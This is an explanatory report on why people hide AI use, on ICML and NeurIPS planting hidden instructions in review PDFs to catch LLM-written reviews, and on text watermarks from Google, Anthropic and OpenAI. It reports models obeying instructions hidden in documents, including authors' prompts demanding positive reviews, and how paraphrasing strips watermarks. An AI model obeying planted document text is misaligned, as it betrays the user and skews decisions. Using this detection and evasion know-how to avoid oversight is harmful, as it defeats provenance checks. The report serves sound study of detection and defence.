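The two code-review results are consistent if the effect depends on whether the reviewer uses AI. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code. If users and non-users there had reacted as they did at the Chinese company, the overall effect would have been about −0.03, well within the Microsoft study's margin of error. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the AI label, which was part of a short message above the code.

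Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who used AI often, which seems to conflict with this. But a reviewer might think an author competent and still trust them less, wondering what else they had delegated. In any case, few fire officers or insurers work at a company like Microsoft, and the public still seems wary of AI in medicine. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated family doctors who advertised their AI use as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it. They were also less willing to book an appointment with the doctors who used AI. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so it may not fade as they replace older patients.

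The penalty for declaring AI use also depends on what the AI did and how clearly the person explains it. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, found that people were far less willing to back projects with heavy AI involvement, but that more explicit disclosure improved their opinion of the creator. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI reviewers by changing only the AI-use statement in 150 ICLR submissions. None gave significantly lower ratings for statements that declared AI help with writing, code or research. All six gave lower ratings on average when AI was declared to have done all the work, and three did so when an AI agent was declared to have planned and run the experiments.

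Schilke told Ober that trust drops further when somebody else reveals a person's AI use, for instance after running a detector, than when the person declares it, and called exposure the worst possible outcome for trust.

### The reasons people give

After ICML's 2026 review round, Kim, Deng and colleagues asked reviewers who had used an LLM whether any of that use might have been inappropriate, and 527 answered in their own words. Those who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often blamed a heavy reviewing load, a lack of time or uncertainty about which uses were acceptable. One reviewer admitted that the LLM may sometimes have changed their final judgement.

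These are also the excuses that make a rule-breaker look best, so they may be incomplete. The confusion was at least partly real, though. Of 1,281 reviewers, 124 said they didn't know which of the two policies they had worked under, even though a reminder had appeared on every paper. (Some may have forgotten, since the survey came two months later, or preferred not to say.)

In everyday work, people more often mention embarrassment and credit. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Others feared that readers would think they had done no work, and some said they would tell colleagues but not clients. Other people see nothing to declare. A participant in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* compared the AI to a friend who listens to ideas and gives advice.

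People also forget what the AI contributed. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites an experiment in which participants often couldn't say, a week later, whether they or the AI had produced a given idea or sentence. They did worst when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. An engineer who writes her declaration a month after the site visit could leave out some of her AI use without meaning to.

### The choice as an inequality

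Suppose a person weighs only cost. Let D be the cost of declaring, p the chance that someone catches her if she hides the AI use, and S the sanction, including the extra loss of trust. Hiding costs her p × S on average, so she declares when

D < p × S

Suppose someone would lose 10 points by declaring AI use (D) and 100 points if caught hiding it (S). If the chance of being caught is 5%, hiding it leads to an average loss of 5 points, so they hide it. At 15%, the average loss is 15 points, so they declare it. The two choices have the same expected loss when the chance of being caught is D ÷ S, or 10%.

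Three measures of AI use under ICML's ban give a rough estimate of p, the chance that concealed use is exposed. Hidden instructions exposed AI use in 1.5% of reviews. Dividing that by the survey's 22.5% gives about 7%, and dividing it by Pangram's 48% gives about 3%. The sanction therefore has to be 15 to 32 times as large as the loss from declaring. This estimate is crude, partly because it mixes percentages of reviews and reviewers. The person's belief about p also matters more than its true value. For a hazard report, which hardly anyone checks for AI use, p may be far lower. If it is 1%, the sanction has to be more than 100 times as large as the loss from declaring.

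The model's biggest omission is conscience. If reviewers had weighed only the risk of getting caught, many more would presumably have ignored the ban. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy. Conscience adds a cost to hiding, c, which a person pays even if nobody finds out:

D < p × S + c

With c = 6, the person who faced a 5% chance of being caught now declares, because hiding costs 11.

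Unclear rules and habit can also lead people not to declare AI use. Someone who thinks her AI use doesn't count, or who uses AI so routinely that she no longer notices, doesn't weigh the consequences of declaring it against those of concealing it. A larger sanction won't change her behaviour unless it makes her reread the rule.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Clearer boundaries should help people who are honestly unsure what to declare. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. The four big societies behind many of these conferences also had policies, but none specified what details a declaration should contain. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose sorting research tasks into those for which disclosure is mandatory, recommended or optional. ICML's experience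 suggests that such a list would have limited effect, because over a third of the surveyed reviewers under its permissive policy reported a use that the policy explicitly forbade. A list can settle honest doubts, but it doesn't relieve the pressure on a reviewer who has several reviews due at once.

The best evidence is for routine declarations that everyone has to fill in. Under ICLR's 2026 disclosure rule, 64% of submissions contained a statement. After the section became mandatory in every paper for 2027, Leysen and colleagues read 160 randomly drawn submissions and found none whose authors claimed to have used no AI. The true share of papers making that claim is therefore probably below 2%. Some of the change may reflect growing AI use during the year, although writing "none" would have taken no effort.

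A likely explanation is that a declaration no longer makes an author look unusual when every paper has one. Schilke and Reimann argue that the loss of trust begins when AI use seems untypical. However, in their earlier experiments, as reported by the trade publication Verdict, trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Participants in those experiments judged only one person's disclosure, though, and had no similar ones to compare it with.

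A mandatory disclosure section doesn't make people tell the whole truth. In the ICLR sample, statements in 61 papers mentioned only help with writing and similar tasks, and some statements were as vague as "research development". If readers penalise authors for letting an AI agent run the experiments, authors have a reason to write that it "assisted". Specific questions make it harder to understate AI use. When 31 academics tried the DAISY form, their statements became more complete and on average 127 characters longer, and they felt no less comfortable disclosing. The study was small and measured completeness rather than accuracy.

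Protecting people who declare AI use would lower D directly. An employer could promise not to discipline anyone for AI use they report honestly, and a conference could hide declarations from reviewers until they have scored the papers. The evidence that such protection would encourage disclosure is indirect. In one of Reif's experiments, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work, and those who imagined using AI expected harsher judgements and were less willing to tell others. At Microsoft, where the AI label carried no detectable penalty, engineers rated their comfort with disclosing AI use in coding at 6.17 out of 7. They may have been comfortable because disclosure was safe, or because they work at a company that sells AI tools.

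People who declare AI use should be protected only from punishment. If a declaration shows that a model chose the hazard ratings, the owner has good reason to trust those ratings less, and no promise to the engineer should prevent the owner from doing so.

Approved tools that keep records would make hidden use easier to trace, and people wouldn't have to remember when they had used AI. Respondents to the ICML survey repeatedly proposed that conferences provide a vetted LLM with logs. But nobody would have to use it. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a study of a science organisation whose staff preferred a commercial AI tool to the approved internal ones. Among the LLMs for which ICML reviewers specified a type of access, only 16% were enterprise or university versions. An engineer who wants to hide her AI use can use her phone instead, so approved tools mainly help people who already intend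 to follow the rules.

In theory, heavier sanctions make people more likely to declare AI use: doubling S from 100 to 200 halves the chance of being caught needed to make declaring worthwhile, from 10% to 5%. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* suggests that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply if the organisation enforces its policy strictly. Without enforcement, the chance of being caught is close to zero, so a larger sanction adds little deterrence. A larger sanction also does more harm to anyone wrongly accused, and it gives an engineer who remembers an undeclared use after signing a stronger reason to keep quiet. A period for penalty-free corrections would be a simple way to fix the last problem.

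### Whether bans teach concealment

The inequality also gives the clearest argument against bans. Under a ban, declaring AI use means confessing to a violation, so the loss from declaring, D, includes the sanction. With the earlier numbers, D rises from 10 to 110. People who hide their use lose at most 100, even if they are certain to be caught, so someone who weighs only these losses never declares. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite La Rosa and Nasser, who argue that prohibitions mainly create incentives to conceal. Some ICML respondents complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

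Bans are meant to reduce AI use, and ICML's did, judging by Pangram's results in the randomised experiment. Permission didn't end rule-breaking either, since some people under the permissive policy still used AI in forbidden ways. It is therefore too strong to say that a ban mainly makes people hide their AI use. It gives some people a reason to hide it, but persuades others to do the work themselves.

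Whether that trade is worth making depends on which uses the ban covers. A total ban on AI in hazard assessments would also forbid an engineer from finishing her own list and then asking an AI what she had missed, which improves the result in Siddique's model. If she did it anyway, she would have to hide where hazard 15 came from. A narrower rule could forbid her only from letting the AI choose the ratings, and allow her to declare any other use without penalty.

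## Hidden instructions planted in documents

ICML enforced its 2026 ban on AI in peer review by adding a hidden instruction to each paper's PDF, telling any LLM that read the file to include certain phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would usually submit those phrases too.

The method exploits a security weakness called indirect prompt injection. An LLM receives the user's request and the document together as text, and it sometimes follows an instruction in the document as if the user had typed it. Security researchers normally try to prevent this, but Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, turned it into a test with a known limit on false accusations. Nihar Shah, who worked on that paper, later used the test at ICML as the conference's scientific integrity chair.

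### How the test works

1. The organisers make a long list of phrases.
2. They pick one at random for each review.
3. They hide an instruction to use it in the file, for example in white letters on a white page.
4. When the review comes back, they search it for the phrase they planted.

Choosing the phrase at random protects honest reviewers because their writing style doesn't affect which phrase the organisers draw. A test that looked for words LLMs overuse would repeatedly flag an honest reviewer who wrote that way.

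Suppose the list has N phrases and a human-written review happens to contain k of them. The planted phrase is equally likely to be any of the N, so the chance of a false match is k ÷ N. One list that Rao and colleagues tried has 109,989 invented citations, each made from a common surname and a year. A human-written review that happened to contain three of them would have a 3 in 109,989 chance of a false match.

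A conference tests thousands of reviews, so even a tiny risk for each could add up to a wrongful accusation. Organisers therefore need to control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of flagging at least one human-written review in the set. A standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk equally among the reviews. With 10,022 reviews and a total risk of 1%, each review may carry a risk of about one in a million. But the smallest risk this test can achieve for a review that contains its planted citation is 1 in 109,989, which is too high for the test to flag any review under this correction.

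Rao and colleagues instead add up the risks that the reviews actually carry:

chance of at least one false flag ≤ (k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + …) ÷ N

Most human reviews contain no phrase from the list and add nothing to the total. The 10,022 reviews in this example come from ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and contained about 320 matches with the list of citations. The limit is therefore 320 ÷ 109,989, or about 0.3%. If the total is too high, the organisers set aside the most common phrases, or the reviews that contain the most of them, until the total is low enough. They do this without looking at which phrase they planted where, since the guarantee would otherwise fail.

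The list has to be long and its phrases rare. Rao and colleagues also tried 1,000 rare technical terms, but the average ICLR 2021 review contained 4.6 of them. By the same calculation, flagging every match would produce about 46 false accusations. The table shows how three kinds of phrase performed. For the last column, Rao and colleagues mixed 100 AI-written reviews containing planted phrases into the ICLR 2021 reviews.

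| Planted phrase | Possible phrases | AI reviews that contained it (range across models) | AI reviews caught with a family-wise error rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 100% |
| Five set opening words | 1,200 | 80–96% | 6% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 0% |

With the family-wise error rate controlled, the test falsely flagged none of the ICLR 2021 reviews and none of 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. When a second LLM reworded the review, the invented citations remained in 94% to 100% of cases.

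These experiments used models such as GPT-4o, which are now old. ICML's organisers ran their own tests shortly before the submission deadline in January 2026, and most of the leading models followed the hidden instructions over 80% of the time.

### What ICML found and whom it punished

ICML planted two phrases in each paper, drawn at random from a dictionary of 170,000. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion. Software searched the reviews for both phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

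The search found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML deleted all 795 reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed these reviewers from the reviewer pool and deleted the rest of their reviews.

ICML penalized reviewers who were also authors most harshly. It requires authors to supply reviewers in return for having their own papers reviewed, and 398 of the 506 reviewers were reviewing on this basis. The conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. (Its announcement originally linked these papers to all 506 reviewers, which it later corrected.) Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and area chairs had to replace reviews that other papers lost.

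ICML put the family-wise error rate at 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This is much larger than one in ten billion because it covers about 53,000 reviews, each of which may contain several dictionary phrases by coincidence. If each review contained eight, for example, there would be 28 pairs per review and about 1.5 million pairs in total. Dividing 1.5 million by 14 billion gives roughly 0.0001.

This figure covers only coincidence, not clerical mistakes or honest reviewers who find the hidden text and obey it because they take it for an official requirement. Blind reviewers might be at particular risk, since a screen reader could read the instruction aloud. The manual checks should catch some of these cases, but nobody can calculate how many. Reassuringly, some of the accused reviewers wrote to ICML to admit the violation, though ICML doesn't give a number.

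### Why a planted phrase is stronger evidence than a detector score

The makers of an AI-text detector estimate its error rate from other people's writing, and that estimate may be wrong for a particular reviewer or a newer way of writing. Organisers who plant phrases choose them at random, which limits the chance of a coincidental match. If people had written all 53,000 reviews under the ban without AI, a detector with an error rate of one in a thousand would have wrongly flagged 53 of them. ICML's method had a one in 10,000 chance of producing even one coincidental match.

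Using AI to polish text often misleads detectors, but it is also less of a problem with hidden instructions. If a reviewer pastes only her own paragraph into a chatbot to correct the English, the chatbot never receives the marked file, so the planted phrases don't appear in her review.

A match therefore shows that an AI processed the file and that some of its output ended up in the review, but not that the AI judged the paper. A reviewer could read the paper, write notes on its faults, and then upload both and ask for a tidy version. Her review would contain the same two phrases as one by somebody who never opened the paper. ICML acknowledged this, saying that it was not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, which it didn't need to do because the ban covered all AI use.

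*AI's latest casualty* argues that it is reasonable to suspect that reviewers in the 51 repeat cases had outsourced the thinking itself. This is a fair suspicion, because someone who pastes AI output into most of her reviews is probably not doing much of the work. But a reviewer who always has an LLM write up her own notes would also repeatedly upload papers and copy text. An organiser who wanted to punish delegated judgement would need her notes or chat history to tell the difference.

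Under ICML's permissive policy, the same match is even weaker evidence of a violation. Reviewers could upload papers to a language model and use it to polish their reviews, so a review could contain a planted phrase without breaking the rules. The test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews written under that policy, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues, and ICML took no action.

### How much AI use the method finds

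About 63% of ICML's reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, worked under the ban. The method caught 506 of them, or 4.6%, but 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. The survey left out people who had already been caught. If 22.5% of the remaining 10,500 reviewers used an LLM, that adds about 2,360 people to the 506, and the method caught about 18% of the 2,866 total.

This chance of exposure is higher than the rough 7% that comes from dividing the share of flagged *reviews* by the share of reviewers who admitted AI use, because each reviewer wrote about five reviews and one match was enough to expose them. By the earlier inequality, with an 18% chance of exposure, the sanction has to be about six times the loss from declaring, rather than 15 times or more.

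Some of the other 82% of cases may have been outside the test's scope. The survey counted any LLM use, including polishing a paragraph or asking about related work, while the test could detect only output from an LLM that had read the marked file. However, the survey probably understates how many reviewers broke the ban, which would make the true coverage lower than 18%.

Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers said they had used an LLM, but only 2.9% of reviews contained the planted phrases. These reviewers had less reason to hide their AI use, so the gap suggests that most LLM use in reviewing doesn't leave planted phrases behind, even when reviewers aren't trying to avoid detection.

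ICML said that the method might catch only the most careless cases. The method was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period. Some reviewers may have responded by hiding their AI use more carefully, and others by obeying the ban. A count of matches can't distinguish between these two groups, so the absence of a planted phrase is weak evidence that a reviewer didn't use AI.

### The dispute over NeurIPS 2026

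NeurIPS adopted the same approach later in 2026, and some reviewers objected when they found the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found an instruction in the first of the eight papers he had to review. He assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate the review and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it online. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports his worry that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

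Auer's first guess was reasonable. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes published papers containing their authors' instructions to AI reviewers. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook strictly prohibits authors from planting such instructions, so a reviewer who found one had grounds to report the paper. The organisers told reviewers who mentioned the text not to penalise individual papers, but this couldn't help a paper whose reviewer never mentioned it.

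Some authors defend planting their own instructions on the same grounds as the organisers. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes one who compares it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since nothing happens if no one breaks the rules. ICML replies that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe has done wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The bribery comparison fits an instruction to praise the paper much better than it fits an organiser's instruction to add a harmless phrase, which gives neither side an advantage.

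Auer objected more broadly that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship between a conference and its reviewers. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Shah told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the approach at ICML because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text. He helped invent the method and ran it, so his impression isn't neutral. Several respondents to ICML's survey praised the method but added that it was "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

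Much of the damage to trust seems avoidable. A conference could tell reviewers in advance that it marks its files, without revealing the phrases. It could also ask them to report any hidden text and not hold it against the authors. Openness doesn't seem to make the test useless, since ICML caught 506 people with a method that was already public.

The phrases planted at NeurIPS included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. That is acceptable if the organisers draw phrases at random from a long list and correct for the common ones. But Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and in the organisers' copy of her own. If the phrases were also the same in every paper, the guarantee against coincidental matches would no longer hold, and a reviewer who often uses those phrases could match every time.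 The organisers said they couldn't discuss the details without making the method less effective, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence from a match would be.

### Use outside peer review

The method suits work in which one party gives another a file, forbids them to put it through an AI, and receives written text in return, as when reviewers assess grant applications. When Rao and colleagues planted invented citations in 52 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, GPT-4o included them in 89% of its reviews. A public body could also use the method when it pays outside experts to assess bids for a contract.

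The owner of the ammonia plant could hide an instruction in the drawings he sends to the engineer, asking any model that reads them to include a certain phrase in its output. If the phrase appears in her report and she has stated that she used no AI, he has good reason to ask for her notes and chat history. If she has declared that she gave the drawings to a model after finishing her own list, he learns nothing new from the phrase. Its absence would be weak evidence that she didn't use AI, especially because a model may read a drawing as an image and never process the hidden text.

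He would also have to choose the phrase carefully, because it might stay in the report. A fire officer could mistake an odd technical term for a real component. Invented citations worked best in the experiments, but they would be a bad choice for documents going to court, where judges already see citations to cases that don't exist. A distinctive but empty phrase is safer, provided the list of possible phrases is long enough.

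Planting instructions is unsafe in any file that an authorised AI has to read. Suppose a hospital uses an approved system to summarise referral letters, and someone hides an instruction in the letters to catch doctors who paste them into unapproved chatbots. The approved system may follow the instruction too and put a meaningless phrase in a patient's summary, where a doctor could mistake it for a finding. NeurIPS faced a version of this problem because, according to its handbook, it planned an experiment in which reviewers could use an LLM supplied by the conference for some papers and no LLM for others. A conference that does this needs to give its own LLM copies without the hidden instructions.

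Courts have another reason for caution, because hidden text can influence a decision as well as mark a document. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT and Gemini followed instructions hidden in 100 computer science papers 78% of the time. Some of the instructions were to write a positive review regardless of the paper's quality. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions to AI systems in court filings and hid more after being caught. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had warned a year earlier that such text could bias a summary without being seen by the judge. A court that wants to rely on AI summaries therefore needs software that ignores instructions in documents. But as AI companies get better at building such software, planted phrases will catch fewer reviewers who use AI.

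## Watermarks added by the AI model

An AI company builds a model watermark into the way its model picks words, so the watermark doesn't depend on the AI following an instruction in the file, as a planted phrase does. The owner of the ammonia plant wouldn't have to prepare anything before sending out his drawings, but he would need the AI company's help to test the report for the watermark.

### How a secret key leaves a pattern

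An LLM gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and its software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where the next word could easily be "grey" or "overcast" and the choice hardly matters to readers. A watermark uses a secret key to make many such choices, which leaves a pattern that someone with the key can find.

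*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed one of the first schemes, the green list. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the key and the preceding token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then makes green tokens more likely by adding a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for each one. The lists change at each step, so the scheme doesn't favour any word throughout the text. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a passage.

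A text without the watermark contains green tokens only by chance. If they make up a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. When the detector finds s green tokens, it calculates how far that is above the expected number, in standard deviations:

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a 200-token passage, with a green list that covers a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25), chance alone would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5 ≈ 6.124. If the passage contains 90, then z = 40 ÷ 6.124 ≈ 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked passages would score that high, so the watermark is almost certainly there. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z > 4, which an unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. This passage would need at least 75 green tokens to pass that threshold.

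Now suppose somebody edits the passage until only 65 green tokens remain. Then z = 15 ÷ 6.124 ≈ 2.4, and the detector reports no watermark. About 1% of unmarked passages would score at least that high, so someone who tested 10,000 honest reports would see such a score about 100 times. The score might make an investigator curious about one report, but it isn't enough to accuse or clear the writer.

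The formula treats every token as independent evidence, which can make a match look more convincing than it is. If an engineer writes "in the event of a refrigerant leak" thirty times, the same green tokens recur thirty times, and a naive detector counts each repetition as new evidence. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-test produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. An investigator should therefore ask how the detector performed on real, unwatermarked reports of the same type.

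### Why formulaic text carries little signal

A watermark works only where the model has more than one plausible next word. Suppose δ is 2 and the model considers two words equally likely, one green and one red. The green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives a red word a probability of 99.9%, the same δ raises the combined probability of the green alternatives only from 0.1% to 0.7%, so the red word will almost certainly appear anyway. In Anthropic's example, the text mentions Newton's *Principia*, and the only correct next word is "Mathematica".

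Hazard reports contain many valve numbers, names of standards, chemical terms and stock warnings. The model has little choice of wording for these, so a page of them may carry less watermark signal than a paragraph of ordinary explanation.

Watermarks are also harder to detect in short passages because z grows with the square root of the length. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the example with 90 out of 200, a passage of 50 tokens reaches a z of only 3.3. It takes about 75 tokens to reach 4, and one row of a hazard table is usually shorter than that.

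### SynthID-Text and the Gemini test

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which uses tournament sampling. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, scores them using the watermarking key and the preceding tokens, and keeps the higher-scoring ones in each round until one remains.

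Suppose that in a single match the model gives "grey" a 60% chance and "overcast" 40%. The software draws two candidates, gives each word a score of 0 or 1, and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. Both candidates are "grey" 36% of the time and "overcast" 16% of the time, so the scores make no difference in those cases. The other 48% of the time there is one of each, and each word wins half of these matches because the scores are effectively random. "Grey" therefore still appears 36 + 24 = 60% of the time overall.

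The winners' scores, however, are higher than chance. When the candidates differ, the winner has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time, so the average score is

0.52 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.62

Unmarked text would average 0.5. The detector recalculates the scores for a passage and checks whether their average is too high. The full method uses more candidates and several rounds, which strengthens the signal. If the model is certain of the next word, the candidates are all the same and the average stays at 0.5, so SynthID-Text has the same trouble with formulaic text.

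The green list, by contrast, changes the average. With the same two words, δ = 2 and γ = 0.25, the share of "grey" falls from 60% to about 58%, a small distortion of the model's writing. SynthID-Text also has a mode that accepts some distortion in return for a stronger watermark, according to Nature Asia. Even in the undistorted mode, a fixed key makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification*.

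Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot. It found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between marked and unmarked responses, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the test itself, published only aggregate results, and used the mode designed to preserve quality. The test measured whether users liked the answers, not how often the detector finds the mark.

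Nemecek and colleagues studied both questions on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model 500 prompts and compared watermarked answers with unwatermarked ones. They also compared two sets of unwatermarked answers that differed only in the random numbers used to generate them. In prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a new set of random numbers did. In code, the share of correct programs didn't measurably change on one model and fell by 3.1 percentage points on the other.

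Detection was much weaker. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and in 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code it did barely better than chance, partly because at least a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. The public version of SynthID-Text also includes a trained detector that might have done better, but the researchers did not use it.

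### Which models mark their text

Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. As of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all current Claude models and many older ones as watermarking their text worldwide, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably under some settings. An investigator also has to check when the text was written, because Claude models began marking text only after August 2026.

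Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google has watermarked text from the Gemini app and website since 2024, and that its researchers believed this was the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark.

OpenAI announced a narrower scheme on 5 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Over the following weeks, the company planned to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only for users in the EU. Business customers who build on its models can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default. Text that an engineer in Birmingham or Sydney generates with ChatGPT therefore probably has no watermark.

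OpenAI's textGrain combines randomly drawn lists like Kirchenbauer's with a sampling method that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It also limits how much the watermark can reduce the model's variety, so that repeated answers don't become too similar. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this makes the watermark harder to detect.

Meta and Microsoft have signed the EU's code on marking AI content, but a signature doesn't show which of their products already mark text.

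Open-weight models are the largest gap in watermarking. Whoever runs one controls the software that draws its tokens and can leave the watermark out. A widely used open-source library includes SynthID-Text, so a hospital that hosts its own model could turn it on, but an engineer who wants to hide her AI use would have no reason to. Researchers are trying to build marks into the models' weights instead, but anyone who has the weights can change them, which could remove the mark.

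### Who can run the test

Stellman notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) that most people cannot test for Claude's watermark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use its detector. The ammonia plant's owner and insurer do not fit well into either company's eligible groups, although a safety regulator might get access to Anthropic's detector.

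Companies have a reason to keep their keys secret, because someone with a key could add the watermark to text the model never wrote. It is possible to design a watermark that anyone can check but only the provider can add, though the big providers have not adopted one for text.

To test routinely for watermarks, an institution needs access to a detector for every model that people might have used. The detectors can't substitute for one another, because each provider uses its own key and often its own method. Running more detectors raises the risk of a false accusation. If five detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and err independently, about 5% of honest reports will set off at least one. The institution also needs permission to send confidential text to the companies that run the detectors.

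Nemecek and colleagues found in September 2026 that no AI provider had disclosed how it calibrated its watermark detector, and that anyone who disputes a result has to rely on the tools of the company that produced it. OpenAI published some detection rates the following month. Its detector reports whether it finds the watermark but doesn't identify the user.

Anthropic likewise says that nobody can trace Claude's mark to a person or organisation. Outsiders can't confirm this, because a company could give each customer a different key without visibly changing the text. Either way, an investigator who gets a positive result still has to find out who used the model.

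### How much of the mark survives

At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. The detection rate was "substantially lower" for mathematics. After 25% of the words had changed, the detector found the watermark in 17% of cases. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

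Outside evaluations of rewriting are at least as discouraging. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested whether watermarks could serve as forensic evidence. SynthID-Text's detector found the watermark in 59 texts, about 20% of those tested, but in only one of those 59 after paraphrasing. No detected watermark from the green list or a close variant survived paraphrasing. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 5.4% for SynthID-Text, well above the 1% that Nemecek and colleagues set for their own detector. The low initial detection rate suggests that the settings were part of the problem, so these results may not carry over to Gemini or Claude.

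*VOW* (2026), which proposes a way to verify watermark results, compared several schemes and found that none were reliably detectable after a recent OpenAI model paraphrased the text. Replacing words with synonyms reduced detectability much less.

| Watermark | Text tested | Share detected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, public version | 200 tokens of prose | 39% | Nemecek and colleagues |
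| SynthID-Text, public version | 400 tokens of prose | 56–59% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| SynthID-Text | Paraphrased | 49.8% | 2025 results cited in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* |
| SynthID-Text | Translated | 23.2% | 2025 results cited in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* |
| SynthID-Text | Paraphrased, after the detector had found the mark | 1 of 59 texts | *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* |
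| textGrain | 200 tokens on psychology | about 80% | OpenAI, cited by Rijo |
| textGrain | 400 tokens on psychology | about 95% | OpenAI, cited by Rijo |
| textGrain | 25% of words changed | 17% | OpenAI, cited by Rijo |

These tests used different models, texts and detectors, so the table doesn't show that textGrain is better than SynthID-Text. The two paraphrasing results for SynthID-Text differ greatly, so none of these rates is a reliable guide to a particular case unless the settings are known. Anthropic says only that light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark and that a complete rewrite will.

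An engineer who corrects a draft, moves paragraphs and replaces vague wording may also weaken the watermark without meaning to hide anything. As with planted phrases, a user who pastes the output unchanged is easier to catch than one who edits it.

### What the law requires

AI providers are adding new watermarks mainly because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires them to mark their systems' output. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the technical methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

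The article exempts AI systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's text. Much polishing may therefore be exempt, though a provider can still mark the polished text.

The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in June 2026. About 190 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

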